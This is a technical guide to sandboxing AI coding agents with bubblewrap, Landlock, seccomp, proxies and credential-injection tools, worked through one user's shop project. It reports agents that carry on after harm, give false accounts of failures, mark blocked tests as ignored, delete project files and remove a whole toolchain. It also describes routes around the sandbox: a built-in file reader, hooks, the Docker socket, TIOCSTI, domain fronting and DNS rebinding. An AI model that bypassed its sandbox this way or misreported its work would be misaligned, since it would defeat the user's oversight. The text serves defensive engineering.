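| Average tool calls per task | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files in the project | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Files outside the project | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
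| Files outside, reached through a symbolic link | 1.0 | 2.4 | 5.7 |

Claude Code asked the user before running most commands, and the test program approved whatever it could, so its commands were rarely refused. Codex first ran a command in its sandbox. If the sandbox blocked the command, Codex asked for approval and reran it outside. Gemini CLI completed 75% of the tasks, compared with 98% for Claude Code. In most of Gemini CLI's failures, its built-in policy blocked access to a path outside the project. The researchers attribute Gemini CLI's extra calls to retries after failed attempts.

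The table shows that refusals can lead to several extra calls. It doesn't show how many of those calls are due to the model, because each harness used a different model and enforced a different policy. The models also date from early 2026, and newer ones may make fewer or more attempts before stopping.

When an agent requests wider access, the person who must decide may not be able to judge the request. In another part of the study, the researchers gave agents routine commands with hidden destructive effects, such as a build that also deleted source files. Codex hit a sandbox restriction and asked to run the command outside the sandbox. Its request showed the command but not the effects, so the researchers did not count it as preventing harm.

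According to the researchers, repeated offers to run commands without the sandbox push users to turn it off altogether. In 41 of the reports they collected, the sandbox was a poor fit for the work, blocking test suites or builds that the user wanted while leaving other files exposed. The same can happen with other protections. One user of the code editor Cursor disabled its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

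Missing files also prompt agents to attempt repairs. The agent-sandbox developers see both missing-file and permission errors, because their wrapper hides paths when it uses bubblewrap and refuses access when it uses Landlock. According to the *Security Policy*, an agent that has not been told about the sandbox typically tries to repair its surroundings after either error. It may repeat the command with `sudo`, edit files in `/etc` or install a package. The developers give no counts, so this claim rests on their experience. It is consistent with one report collected by Zhong and colleagues, in which an agent that set out to fix a missing header file removed the whole toolchain.

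Neither source tests whether hiding a path leads to fewer workarounds than refusing access, because neither gives the same model the same task and changes only the error. A harness developer could easily run this test by repeating one task many times with `.env` absent, masked and denied. They could then count further attempts to get the file, requests for wider access, new files created in its place, and final reports that name the true cause.

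The benefit of hiding a file probably depends on whether the task needs it. If Ana asks for a change to the page layout, the agent has no use for the password, and hiding it mainly keeps the agent from coming across it during a search. If she asks why the shop cannot connect to its database, the missing password is an obstacle whichever error the agent gets. Even with the file hidden, the agent still has a reason to look for another copy, for example in the project's history.

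*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) makes a different argument for a small file tree. It describes a sandbox as a "cognitive boundary" that removes irrelevant files and other state from what the model has to reason about. The paper does not test this conceptual argument, but it is plausible for Ana's other projects, because an agent that cannot see them will not search them or edit one by mistake. The argument does not apply to files that matter to the task.

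### When the agent takes a hidden file for a missing one

Suppose Ana works with the persistent overlay described earlier and has deleted `.env` inside it. The agent can't see the file, but it still exists in her real shop. She asks the agent to find out why the tests fail. The agent follows the README's instruction to create `.env` from the template `.env.example`, fills in placeholder values and reports that the file was missing. Ana then copies the agent's changes into the shop, and the new file replaces the one with her real password.

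The agent acted reasonably, given what it could see. If the profile had denied `.env` with a stand-in instead, the tool could not have created a file under that name, and the error would have pointed to the true cause. A masked, empty `.env` also blocks the new file, but it looks as if somebody had deleted the contents. Whether the file seems missing or empty, the agent may change the source code so that the shop starts without a password, even though nothing in the project is broken.

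Ana cannot count on the agent to notice such a mistake. In the harmful cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68% of the time and gave a false account of what had happened 11% of the time. These were cases of real damage or demonstrated attacks that people had chosen to publish, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary work, or about hidden files in particular. They are still a reason to check an agent's explanation of a failed build from a terminal outside the sandbox.

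Ordinary programs react to missing files too. Beck's *Pledge, and Unveil, in OpenBSD* presents `unveil` alongside an older call, `pledge`, with which a program declares the kinds of system call it will use. The kernel kills a program that breaks its pledge, but a program that fails to access a file under `unveil` gets an error and continues, so the choice of error affects what it does next. According to OpenBSD's *Unveil can affect program behaviour*, the developers soon saw that they had to distinguish a missing file from a refused one for programs to behave normally.

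Hiding suits optional files. Many programs look for a settings file in the home directory and use their defaults if there is none, but stop with an error if the file exists and they cannot open it. Hiding a file that the program needs can cause confusing failures. OpenBSD's *unveil* manual page warns that programs "misbehave badly when their files unexpectedly disappear", and calls it dangerous to remove arbitrary parts of the file system from arbitrary programs. OpenBSD intends `unveil` for developers who know which files their own program uses, and the limits it sets do not carry over when that program replaces itself with another.

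Bubblewrap restricts programs whose developers never planned for it, which OpenBSD warns against. For example, *ai-jail* can use it to mask `/etc/machine-id`, a file with a permanent identifier for the computer that some agents read for telemetry. It does not mask the file by default. According to its documentation, some software fails without the identifier, notably some services of D-Bus, which programs on a Linux desktop use to exchange messages.

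Hiding can also mislead the person who investigates a failure. Ana's terminal shows a `.env` file that the agent reports as missing. The *ai-jail* documentation has to explain, citing an issue in the project's tracker, that an agent's missing settings and login under `--private-home` are intended and not a bug.

On OpenBSD, `lastcomm` marks a finished process with a "U" if `unveil` prevented a file access. Bubblewrap keeps no such record, and looking up a path that is absent from the sandbox fails like any other lookup of a missing file, so there is no refusal to record. A harness can make up for this by logging the profile it used for each command. Users of *ai-jail* can run it with `--dry-run` to see what the sandbox would do without starting it.

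### Work that disappears

A temporary directory can cause a more serious misunderstanding, because writing to it succeeds. According to *ai-jail*'s documentation, only the project directory is persistent by default. The project's parent and sibling directories, `/tmp`, and the parts of the home directory that the wrapper does not mount from the host exist only in memory. If the agent clones a repository into one of these places, the clone disappears when the session ends. The documentation warns that the agent "cannot tell from inside the sandbox", because the file system looks writable.

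The loss can be worse if the agent moves files. Suppose Ana asks it to turn the payment code into a separate package. It creates `/home/ana/payments` beside the shop, moves the code there, runs the tests and correctly reports that they all pass. When the session ends, the new package disappears with the temporary file system. The shop is a mount of the real directory, so the old code has been permanently removed from it. Unless git or a backup has a copy, the code is lost.

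Ana can avoid this by using *ai-jail*'s `--rw-map` option to give the package a real directory before the session. The agent can also copy its work into the project or push it to a remote repository before the sandbox ends. But both remedies work only if someone expects the loss.

A profile can instead make the unexpected places read-only, so that the first write fails while the agent can still choose somewhere else. The `--remount-ro /` option from the section on profiles does this. To let npm keep writing its cache and logs, Ana can give it a small temporary directory of its own and put these two lines after the other mounts:

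```
    --tmpfs /home/ana/.npm \
    --remount-ro / \
```

The shop, `/tmp` and `/home/ana/.npm` stay writable. Creating `/home/ana/payments` now fails with "Read-only file system". Here the refusal is better than a write that appears to succeed, since nobody expects to find finished work in `/tmp` or npm's cache.

### Whether to hide the policy file

The designer of a harness that reads its policy from a file has to decide whether the agent may read that file too. *ai-jail* hides its project file, `.ai-jail`, by default, while Codex shows the model which paths are forbidden. An `.ai-jail` file contains the forbidden patterns and their exceptions, so a hostile reader would learn which files Ana values and where her rules have gaps.

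The case for letting the agent read the policy is that it can then plan within the rules and ask for exactly the access it lacks, instead of finding each limit by failing. *Open design*, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, also supports disclosure, because it holds that a protection mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works. If a profile keeps `.aws` out of the sandbox, an agent that reads the profile still cannot access `.aws`.

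The file is also hard to hide completely. According to ai-jail's documentation, users should commit `.ai-jail` to the repository if the policy belongs to the project. The repository's history then contains a copy that the mask over the working file does not cover. An agent that is allowed to commit can also accidentally commit the masked, empty version, and a colleague who later downloads it gets an empty policy.

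As with other settings files, protecting the policy from changes is more important than keeping it secret. Storing it in a file outside the project does both. *ai-jail* never mounts the user's global settings file, `~/.ai-jail`, so the agent can't read or change it. Names that are themselves confidential, such as a client's, belong there rather than in the project's file.

### Hiding the contents and announcing the boundary

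Ana can hide files and still tell the agent that some are hidden. Agent-sandbox does this by adding a block of text to the instruction file the agent reads at the start of a session, such as `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code. According to the *Security Policy*, the text tells the agent that it is in a sandbox it cannot switch off, and lists the directories the agent can write to. For a refused path or a missing environment variable, the text refers the agent to a help file on how the user can grant access. It also tells the agent to treat any request to get around the sandbox as prompt injection, and to refuse and report it.

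For each session, the wrapper writes this block into a separate copy of the instruction file and hides the original, so the agent cannot read the version without the block. The developers say, again from their own observation and without figures, that agents with the block report a denial to the user instead of trying to fix it.

Ana could put a shorter version in her own agent's instructions:

```
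Your commands run in a sandbox. Files you write outside
/home/ana/shop disappear, sometimes as soon as a command ends.
Some files, including credentials, are deliberately unavailable
and may look missing or empty. Do not create replacements.
If a task needs one of them, stop and tell me which file or
value you need, and why.
```

This text does not reveal which files exist, so it discloses little of what hiding the paths was meant to protect. A plugin that has taken over the build could recognise the sandbox from its mount table anyway.

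Capsicum is an older precedent for telling a program about a boundary. It keeps a program away from files it was not given, and the error messages include the reason. According to slides from BSDCan, a conference on BSD operating systems, an ordinary attempt to open a file in capability mode fails with "Not permitted in capability mode". In the design that Watson and colleagues describe, a program can also use the accompanying library to check whether it is running in a sandbox, and can receive further rights while it runs. But developers have to adapt their programs, which took about ten lines for the network tool `tcpdump` and about a hundred for the browser Chromium. Nobody can do this for every program an agent might start.

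Bubblewrap cannot give a running command access to more paths, because it fixes the file tree at launch. If Ana approves a request for access, the harness has to restart the command with a profile that allows it. This is easy when each command has its own sandbox, but when the whole agent runs in one sandbox, as with *ai-jail*, Ana has to restart the agent.

YoloFS, an experimental file system by Zhong and colleagues, avoids the restart. When a command tries to open a file for which the user has set no firm rule, YoloFS pauses the command and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. The user can allow or refuse the access and save the decision as a rule. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses. Afterwards it shows the agent which accesses it blocked, and the researchers argue that this helps agents diagnose failures that a command's output does not explain.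 They did not test this benefit separately, but in their experiment on self-correction, Claude Code saw which files a command had changed and undid hidden damage on its own in 8 of 11 tasks. This at least suggests agents can make good use of accurate information about files.

Instructions cannot replace the sandbox. In 56 of the 290 reports in the same study, the model failed to follow the user's instructions. The model ignored the instruction in 38 of these reports, and the harness dropped it while shortening a long conversation in 28, with some reports involving both. A harness can avoid dropping the text about the sandbox by adding it again after each shortening. If the model ignores the text, the agent may waste time or create an unwanted file, but it still cannot read the password.

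### Choosing a treatment

It makes sense to leave a path out of the sandbox if no task should touch it, to mask it if a program needs a file to exist there, and to deny access if the agent may have good reason to ask for the file.

| Treatment | When it fits | On Ana's machine | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | No task needs the path, or its name is confidential | `.ssh`, `.aws`, her other projects | The agent takes the file for missing and creates a new one |
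| Masked | A program needs the file to exist and can work with an empty or harmless version | A `.env` with a test password, `/etc/machine-id` | The agent takes the stand-in for the real contents |
| Denied | A task may need the file, and the agent should stop and ask | A `.env` with the live shop's password | The agent tries other routes, or the user gets too many requests |

Ana's current profile in practice denies access to `.env`, because of the way bubblewrap mounts `/dev/null` over it. This is sensible for a build that does not need the password, but it would not work for tests that have to connect to a database. For those tests, she can mount a `.env` with the password of a test database, as described earlier. The agent can then read the file and run the tests without asking her for anything. Its instructions should say that the values are only for testing, or the agent may report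 them to her as a mistake in the live shop's settings.

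## Effects that do not go through files

Suppose Ana keeps the mounts in her profile but deletes `--unshare-all`, `--new-session`, `--clearenv` and the other options that do not concern files. The build still cannot open `.ssh` or `.aws`, but it can now upload the source code to any server, connect to a database on Ana's machine, stop her editor, and read any access key in its environment variables. None of this requires opening a file outside the sandbox's tree, so each channel needs its own restriction. Each restriction also stops some legitimate work.

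### Cutting off the network

`--unshare-net`, which `--unshare-all` includes, gives the sandbox its own network namespace. That namespace's only interface is the *loopback*, which programs on the same machine use to connect to each other at 127.0.0.1. According to *koda-sandbox 0.3.0*, a Rust package that adapts Codex's network code, a direct connection to anywhere else fails in the kernel because the namespace has no other route. The sandbox can't reach a name server either, so `npm install` typically fails with a name-lookup error such as `EAI_AGAIN`.

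The sandbox's loopback interface is also separate from Ana's. A test can still start its own server and connect to it, but it can't reach Ana's database at `127.0.0.1:5432`.

Codex's restrictions go further and stop even the first kind of test. This caused a problem when OpenAI's developers used Codex to work on its own code, because the macOS sandbox blocked two tests that started a small local web server. OpenAI reports that Codex sometimes marked these tests as ignored, and that an inattentive reviewer could have accepted the change and disabled them for everyone. The company responded by setting an environment variable, `CODEX_SANDBOX_NETWORK_DISABLED`, which a test can check before it tries to use the network.

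If Ana adds `--share-net` after `--unshare-all`, the sandbox shares the host's whole network. Processes inside can then reach services that listen only on her loopback interface, such as a development database without a password. They can also reach *abstract* Unix sockets, local connection points that mounts can't hide because they have a name but no file.

OpenAI's cloud version of Codex instead works in two phases. According to OpenAI, a setup phase can use the network and the user's secrets to install dependencies. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user enables internet access. Ana could similarly use a separate install profile that has network access but mounts only the package lists and the directory for installed packages, so a malicious install script would find little of value to upload.

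A harness can also fail to enforce its own network settings. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a flaw in the open-source package that Claude Code's sandbox uses. If the policy listed no allowed domains, the package did not properly enforce the network restriction, so the strictest-looking setting could leave the network open. Version 0.0.16 fixed this. Ana can check her own profile by running `in-sandbox curl https://example.com`, which should fail.

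### One download through a proxy

Many tasks need access to only a few internet hosts. For these, Codex and Claude Code run a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for the tools, but only to hosts on a list. The sandbox keeps its separate network namespace, so the harness has to build a single path from the tool to the proxy.

OpenAI's *proxy routing* source code shows how Codex does this. Suppose Ana allows only `registry.npmjs.org`, and the agent runs `npm install date-fns` to add a date library.

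1. Outside the sandbox, the proxy listens on port 3128 of Ana's loopback, and the variable `HTTPS_PROXY` contains that address. Codex's helper looks through the environment for this variable and others like it. If none of them points to a proxy on the same machine, the helper stops without running the command.
2. The helper creates a directory that only Ana's account can enter. It then starts a relay that listens on a Unix socket in this directory and passes all data on to the proxy.
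3. Bubblewrap builds the sandbox with `--unshare-net`. The Unix socket still works, because a process reaches it through the file tree and not through the network.
4. Inside the sandbox, the helper starts a second relay on a free port of the sandbox's own loopback, say 43210. It changes `HTTPS_PROXY` to that port.
5. The helper installs a seccomp filter that stops the command from creating Unix sockets, and then starts npm. The second relay started before the filter, so it can still connect to the first.
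6. npm reads `HTTPS_PROXY`, connects to port 43210 and asks for a connection to `registry.npmjs.org`, port 443. The two relays carry the request to the proxy.
7. The proxy finds the host on its list, looks up its address and connects. From then on it passes encrypted data in both directions, and npm downloads the library.

If npm requests a host that is not on the allowlist, the proxy returns an error naming the rule that blocked it, according to OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy*. Claude Code routes traffic in a similar way, with `socat` as the relay, and prompts the user about each new domain.

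The variable only tells npm where the proxy is. The separate network namespace forces traffic through the proxy, because a program that ignores the variable has no other route to the network. Some harmless programs ignore the variable. Zed's *Sandboxing* warns that SSH, FTP and programs that open their own network connections may fail even after the user has approved a host, and recommends HTTPS addresses over SSH ones. Ana's `git fetch` may therefore work with an `https://` address but fail with one that starts with `git@`.

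### What a host name does not reveal

A list of allowed host names restricts where data goes, but not what the data contains or whose account receives it. If Ana allows `github.com` so the agent can download a package, a tool can also upload her source code to a stranger's repository there. Anthropic warns about allowing such broad domains.

A program can also give a false host name. Claude Code's built-in proxy decides whether to allow a connection based on the host name the program gives, and it does not decrypt the traffic. Some large networks serve many sites from the same machines, so a program may be able to name an allowed site when it connects and then request a different one inside the encrypted traffic, a technique called *domain fronting*.

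Even a true name can lead to the wrong machine, because a domain's owner chooses its address. By default, Codex's proxy blocks names that resolve to Ana's own machine or to a private network, even if they are on the allowlist. This matters especially on rented cloud machines, where programs can often get the machine's credentials from a special local address. But in an attack called *DNS rebinding*, the name resolves to a public address during the check and to a private one when the connection opens. OpenAI says its check reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, and recommends adding a firewall if hostile name servers are a concern. A complete fix would require connecting to the exact address that the proxy checked.

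A proxy has to decrypt the traffic to check more than the server's name. It presents its own certificate to the tool, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real server. The tool must be set up to trust that certificate. Node, for example, normally uses its own list of trusted certificates, so Ana would have to add the proxy's with the variable `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS`.

Codex's proxy has a "limited" mode that allows only `GET`, `HEAD` and `OPTIONS`, the request types that normally leave data on the server unchanged. The proxy has to decrypt HTTPS traffic to apply this rule, so if decryption is off, limited mode blocks HTTPS altogether. Even in limited mode, a `GET` request can leak Ana's secrets, because its address may contain a password.

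### Sockets that lead to other programs

A Unix socket connects two programs on the same machine. The program that answers runs outside the sandbox with its own permissions, so a tool that can reach the socket may get that program to do things the sandbox stops the tool from doing.

| Socket | What the answering program can do for a tool | What stops working without the socket |
|---|---|---|
| Docker | Start a container with any of the host's directories mounted | `docker` and `docker compose` |
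| Desktop session bus | Start a program as Ana, outside the sandbox | Desktop notifications, `systemd-run --user` |
| SSH key agent | Sign logins with Ana's keys | `git push` over SSH with those keys |
| Windows launcher in WSL2 | Start a Windows program | Windows programs called from Linux |

The Docker socket is the most dangerous of these. Docker's background service normally runs as root, and *ai-jail*'s documentation describes access to its socket as effective root access to the host, which bypasses *ai-jail*'s masks, its private home directory and Landlock. *ai-jail* therefore mounts the socket only on request. The SSH agent holds unlocked keys in memory and signs whatever login request it receives, so a tool can use the keys without reading a key file, even when `.ssh` is left out of the sandbox.

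A read-only mount blocks changes to files but not connections to sockets. A whole-machine profile with `--ro-bind / /` therefore exposes every socket that Ana's account can use. Her own profile starts from an empty root and doesn't mount `/run`, where most of these sockets are, so the ones there are absent. A socket inside the shop directory would still be available.

By default, *ai-jail* mounts the directory that holds Ana's session sockets so that programs can open windows. According to its documentation, this can also expose other sockets of the host. Users who run only terminal programs can avoid this with `--no-display`.

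### Filters on socket creation

Where sockets remain visible, a seccomp filter can stop a tool from using them. A program creates a socket with the system call `socket`, whose first argument is a number for the type of socket. The filter can check this number, but it cannot check the path of a socket or a file, so it cannot allow a project's database socket while refusing Docker's.

The filter in *zerobox-linux-sandbox 0.3.3*, which comes from Codex's code, has one mode for commands without network access and another for commands that use the proxy.

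| Operation | No network | Proxy only |
|---|---|---|
| Create an internet socket | Refused | Allowed |
| Create a Unix socket | Allowed | Refused |
| Connect to a socket or listen on one | Refused | Allowed |
| Create a connected pair of Unix sockets | Allowed | Refused |
| Create any other type of socket | Refused | Refused |

The proxy mode blocks Unix sockets so that a tool cannot bypass the relay. In the other mode, a tool can create a Unix socket but cannot connect it to anything. This allowance dates from August 2025, when OpenAI (2025) found that an earlier filter broke `cargo clippy`, a checker for Rust code. The checker communicates with its helper processes through a connected pair of sockets, which does not reach outside the sandbox. The proxy mode blocks such pairs, so similar tools may fail there.

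A filter works only if it covers every way to perform an operation. `io_uring` is a newer Linux interface that lets a program queue operations, including network operations, without making the usual system call for each, so a filter on `socket` and `connect` does not apply to them. In February 2026, OpenAI closed this gap by refusing the three calls that set up and run `io_uring`. Programs that use it for speed have to fall back to ordinary calls.

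The same filter blocks `ptrace` and related calls, which let one process read or control another. This protects the second relay, which runs inside the sandbox and can still create Unix sockets. It also prevents debuggers such as `gdb` from working, even when the agent is only debugging its own program.

Claude Code blocks Unix sockets with a filter that comes in an optional package. According to Anthropic, nothing else blocks them, so without the filter the sandbox restricts files and internet connections but not local sockets. On WSL2, the Linux environment in Windows, a sandboxed command could then start Windows programs. With the filter installed, users can still allow Unix sockets for tools that need them, though Anthropic warns that allowing Docker's socket effectively grants access to the host.

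Landlock is starting to offer finer control. The Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* page lists controls for abstract Unix sockets and for signals to other processes in version 6 of the interface. A later version adds a right for Unix sockets with a path, so a harness can allow one socket by its path and refuse the rest. The developer Jarkko Sakkinen gives Linux 7.1 as the first kernel with this right. His sandbox tool, Landstrip, uses it where available and otherwise falls back to seccomp.

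### Processes and the terminal

Without `--unshare-pid`, a tool shares a PID namespace with Ana's other processes. Because it runs under her account, it can kill her editor or the harness with a signal. It can also read other programs' command lines in `/proc`, which sometimes contain passwords. Bubblewrap's user namespace normally prevents the tool from reading those programs' memory or environment variables.

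A separate process namespace stops the tool from sending signals to outside processes, because the tool has no process numbers for them. To hide their command lines, the profile also needs `--proc /proc`. If it keeps the host's `/proc`, as a plain `--ro-bind / /` does, the tool can still read the host's process list. Codex mounts a fresh `/proc` by default, but its helper can skip this with `--no-proc` in containers that forbid the mount.

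This isolation is a problem when the agent has to work on a program that already runs outside the sandbox. If Ana starts the shop's server in her own terminal, a sandboxed command cannot restart it or attach a debugger to it. The harness can instead start the server inside the sandbox and keep that sandbox open.

A tool can also escape the sandbox through a terminal it shares with Ana's shell. Linux has a terminal request, `TIOCSTI`, that lets a program add characters to the terminal's input as if the user had typed them. Early versions of bubblewrap did not block this, so after the sandbox ended, Ana's shell could read those characters as a command and run it with her full rights. OSV's *CVE-2017-5226* (2017) rates the flaw 10 out of 10 and lists versions up to 0.1.5 as affected.

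The fix was to start the sandboxed program in a new session, which has no controlling terminal, so the kernel refuses the request. Bubblewrap at first always did this, but it interfered with interactive shells, so the project made it an option, `--new-session`. A shell in such a session cannot suspend a program with Ctrl-Z and resume it later. Ana's build does not need this, so her profile includes the option. *ai-jail* often runs an agent that Ana types to directly, and adds `--new-session` only for non-interactive runs and in its strict "lockdown" mode.

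For interactive programs, Arch Linux's manual page recommends a seccomp filter that blocks `TIOCSTI`. The filter can recognize this request because it is a number, not a path. It should compare only the lower 32 bits, since the kernel ignores the rest. From Linux 6.2, an administrator can also disable the request for the whole machine. A harness that collects a command's output through a pipe avoids the problem if it runs the command in its own session and leaves neither its input nor any other open file connected to the terminal.

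### Environment variables and open files

Inherited environment variables reach a tool without passing through the file tree. If Ana's terminal has `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` set when she starts the agent, a build can read the key even when `.aws` is absent from the sandbox. *ai-jail* and Claude Code pass environment variables on by default.

Claude Code's setting `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` removes Anthropic's and cloud providers' credentials from the environment of the programs it starts. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's manual also describes a `sandbox.credentials` setting, in which the user lists further variables to remove. Both settings remove only listed variables, so a token for a less common service can remain. Ana's profile is safer because it clears every variable with `--clearenv` and then sets the ones npm needs. However, she has to find out which variables each program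 uses. If she adds a proxy, for example, she must set `HTTPS_PROXY` again.

`--clearenv` may also leave a copy of the environment variables behind. The sandbox's process 1 is a copy of `bwrap`, and the variables `bwrap` started with can appear in `/proc/1/environ`. Ana can test this by setting a dummy variable in her terminal and running `in-sandbox cat /proc/1/environ`. Removing the secrets before `bwrap` starts is safer, and she can do this by putting `env -i PATH=/usr/bin` in front of `bwrap` in her script.

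If a program needs a secret in an environment variable, the secret should not appear after `--setenv` on the command line, because other programs can read the command lines of running processes. The harness can instead pass the `--setenv` option and its values through the file descriptor that `--args` reads.

A network connection that the tool inherits is as much of a gap as the inherited open directory described earlier. If the harness accidentally passes on an open connection to Ana's database, neither a mask nor a filter on new sockets stops the tool from using it. When OpenAI's developers relaxed the filter for `cargo clippy`, they noted that they still had to rule out inherited sockets. In a later change to the filter, OpenAI argued that keeping dangerous open files away from the tool is a better defence than refusing the calls that use them.

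Ana can list the file descriptors a command inherits with `in-sandbox ls -l /proc/self/fd`. Descriptors 0, 1 and 2 are standard input, output and error, and `ls` itself opens one more to read the directory. The harness should account for any others.

### Memory, processor time and disk

A runaway build can freeze Ana's machine without breaking any rule about files or networks. Bubblewrap can cap the size of a tmpfs with `--size`, but it has no option to limit the memory, processor time or number of processes that a tool uses. `--unshare-all` creates a cgroup namespace, but this sets no limits and only changes how the tool sees its *cgroup*, the group by which the kernel measures and limits resources.

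*ai-jail* uses an older mechanism, limits that each process passes on to its children. By default it allows 4,096 processes and 65,536 open files per process. Lockdown mode lowers these limits to 1,024 and 4,096. The process limit stops a program that endlessly starts copies of itself. Such limits work less well for memory, because a memory limit applies to each process separately, so a build with twenty processes can use twenty times the limit.

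A cgroup limits the total. On a distribution that uses systemd, the program that manages services and user sessions, Ana can start the sandbox inside a cgroup:

```
systemd-run --user --scope \
    -p MemoryMax=4G -p CPUQuota=200% -p TasksMax=512 \
    timeout 10m /home/ana/bin/in-sandbox npm run build
```

This limits the build to 4 gigabytes of memory, the equivalent of two processor cores, and 512 processes and threads. Some systems do not let ordinary users set the processor limit. `timeout` ends the run after ten minutes, and `--die-with-parent` in the profile then kills the processes inside the sandbox. `systemd-run` uses Ana's session bus from outside the sandbox, so the sandbox does not need that socket.

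The memory limit also covers files that the build writes to a tmpfs, including those in a temporary overlay, which `--size` cannot cap. If the build exceeds the limit, the kernel kills one or more of its processes, often with exit status 137. The harness should report the likely cause, because the model might otherwise look for a bug in the code.

None of these settings limits how much disk space the build uses in the shop directory. To limit that, Ana needs a disk quota or a separate fixed-size file system for her projects. If she doesn't want to keep a build's output, she can use the temporary overlay instead.

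### Tools that act through a credential

Some tools are useful only because they change something outside the sandbox. `git push` updates a shared repository, a cloud provider's command-line program creates and deletes servers, and a database client changes records. Each needs a network connection and a credential. Once the sandbox provides both, it cannot distinguish harmful uses from legitimate ones. For example, a command that deletes old test orders can use the same program, host and password as one that deletes every customer's orders.

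A proxy can at least keep the credential out of the sandbox. In Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)*, the sandbox holds only placeholder tokens. The proxy decrypts each request, replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request. A malicious package that steals the placeholder cannot use it elsewhere unless the attacker has taken over the proxy or its certificate key. But while the package runs in the sandbox, it can still send requests through the proxy with Ana's permissions.

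The proxy can limit those rights if it also checks the request. For Claude Code on the web, Anthropic sends all git traffic through a proxy that can check whether a push goes to the configured branch before attaching the real token. Codex's proxy has configurable rules for the same purpose. One example in its documentation covers `POST` and `PUT` requests to GitHub for a single organisation's repositories. The proxy removes any credential the tool supplied and adds the real one. If a host has such rules, the proxy refuses any request to it that matches none of them.

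These checks cover the form of a request more than its meaning. Codex's rules can match the request type, the path and the headers, but not yet the body, so they cannot distinguish a harmless comment on GitHub from one that contains a password. A check on the branch doesn't show whether the new code is good. A push may also trigger automated tests on another machine, which run the agent's code with access to any secrets that machine holds.

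An HTTP proxy that replaces tokens does not work for every service. Requests to Amazon's cloud carry a signature that the client computes from the secret key, so the proxy has to sign them again. Database clients usually don't use HTTP, so they need a different proxy or a direct connection.

The service that receives the request can set limits that the sandbox cannot. Ana can give the agent a read-only database account, a cloud role that can manage test servers but not live ones, and a one-day git token for a single repository. She can also set the repository to reject direct pushes to its main branch. If old orders must be deleted from the live database, the agent can write the command and leave it for Ana to run.

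## Which tools run inside the sandbox, and when commands leave it

A profile restricts only the processes that start inside it. In *per-command sandboxing*, the harness runs in Ana's terminal with all her rights and starts each shell command through bubblewrap, so the agent's other tools may still be able to open files that the shell cannot. In *whole-harness sandboxing*, bubblewrap starts the harness, so every tool runs inside the same sandbox.

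### How a hidden file stays readable

Suppose the profile for shell commands denies `/home/ana/shop/.env`, which holds a password. The model runs `cat .env` and gets "Permission denied". It then calls the harness's built-in file reader with the same path. The reader runs in the harness's own process, so the kernel looks up the path in Ana's full file tree and opens the real file. The harness adds the password to the list of messages and sends the list to the company that runs the model. The model can then write the password into its next shell command, which brings it into the sandbox as ordinary text.

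According to Anthropic, Claude Code's Read, Edit and Write tools follow the permission rules but run outside the sandbox. Read may therefore need Ana's approval before it opens `.env`, but the sandbox's mask on that file does not affect it.

Plug-in servers can open the file too. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is a standard for connecting these separate programs to a harness, which offers their functions to the model as tools. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents and found support for MCP in eight. If Ana installs an MCP server for the shop's database, Claude Code starts it outside the sandbox, so the server can read `.env` to log in. It may then return any data the model can request through its functions.

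A *hook* in a harness is a command that the harness runs automatically at a fixed point, like the git hooks described earlier. Ana might set one that runs `npm run format` after every edit. The hook runs outside the sandbox and executes whatever command `package.json` defines as `format`. Because the agent can edit `package.json`, a command it wrote could read `.env`, `.ssh` and `.aws`.

The code editor Zed warns of a similar gap in its sandbox, which does not cover language servers, the background programs that analyse code during editing. Some language servers run code from the project as part of the analysis, and Zed suggests disabling them.

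### One rule for several tools

Ana can close the gap for the file reader by writing the rule where both tools obey it. In Claude Code, `sandbox.filesystem.denyRead` blocks only sandboxed commands. A permission rule against reading also binds the file reader, and Claude Code adds the path to the sandbox's own list. She can put this in `.claude/settings.json` in the shop:

```
{
  "permissions": {
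    "deny": ["Read(/.env)"]
  }
}
```

A single leading slash means the project directory in these rules but the file system root in the sandbox settings. A path copied from one to the other can therefore protect the wrong file without causing an error.

According to OpenAI, Codex applies its sandbox boundary to built-in file operations and to the commands it starts. For plug-in tools, OpenAI describes approvals instead. Codex always asks for approval before it calls a tool labelled destructive, which helps only if the plug-in's author labelled the tool correctly.

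Neither kind of rule stops an MCP server or a hook from opening a file by itself, but Ana can start those programs in their own sandboxes. For the formatter, she only has to change the hook's command to `/home/ana/bin/in-sandbox npm run format`. The database server needs a different profile, with a route to the database and a read-only account, because her build profile has no network access and hides the password.

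### One sandbox around the whole harness

Claude Code uses Anthropic's sandbox runtime to isolate shell commands. The runtime's `srt` command can also wrap all of Claude Code, so that the file reader, MCP servers and hooks run in the same sandbox as the shell. For sessions that skip all permission prompts, Anthropic recommends wrapping the whole program this way or running it in a container or virtual machine. It considers the per-command sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work.

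A sandbox around the whole harness must allow everything the harness needs. Claude Code must reach Anthropic's servers and write to `~/.claude`, and it usually needs its login. A compromised package in Ana's build would then run in the same sandbox as that login, whereas a tight sandbox for the build alone would leave the login out. Ana can also use both, with a broad sandbox around the harness and a narrow one around each command. The outer profile must then omit `--disable-userns`, because the inner `bwrap` has to create a user namespace.

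The wider sandbox also has to protect settings files from changes, because a newly added hook or MCP server would run without a sandbox the next time Ana starts Claude Code outside it. The runtime already blocks writes to several of these files and directories in the project, including `.mcp.json`, `.claude/commands` and `.git/hooks`. Ana has to list the rest under `denyWrite`, which takes precedence over `allowWrite`. On Linux the runtime compiles its list of protected files once, at launch, so it does not protect a repository that the agent clones during the session. Anthropic advises users to review what an unattended session created.

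A successful start also does not confirm that the runtime loaded a settings file. If the default settings file does not exist, the runtime still starts, but it blocks the network and confines writes to a few built-in paths. If the file exists but is empty or invalid, the runtime does not start.

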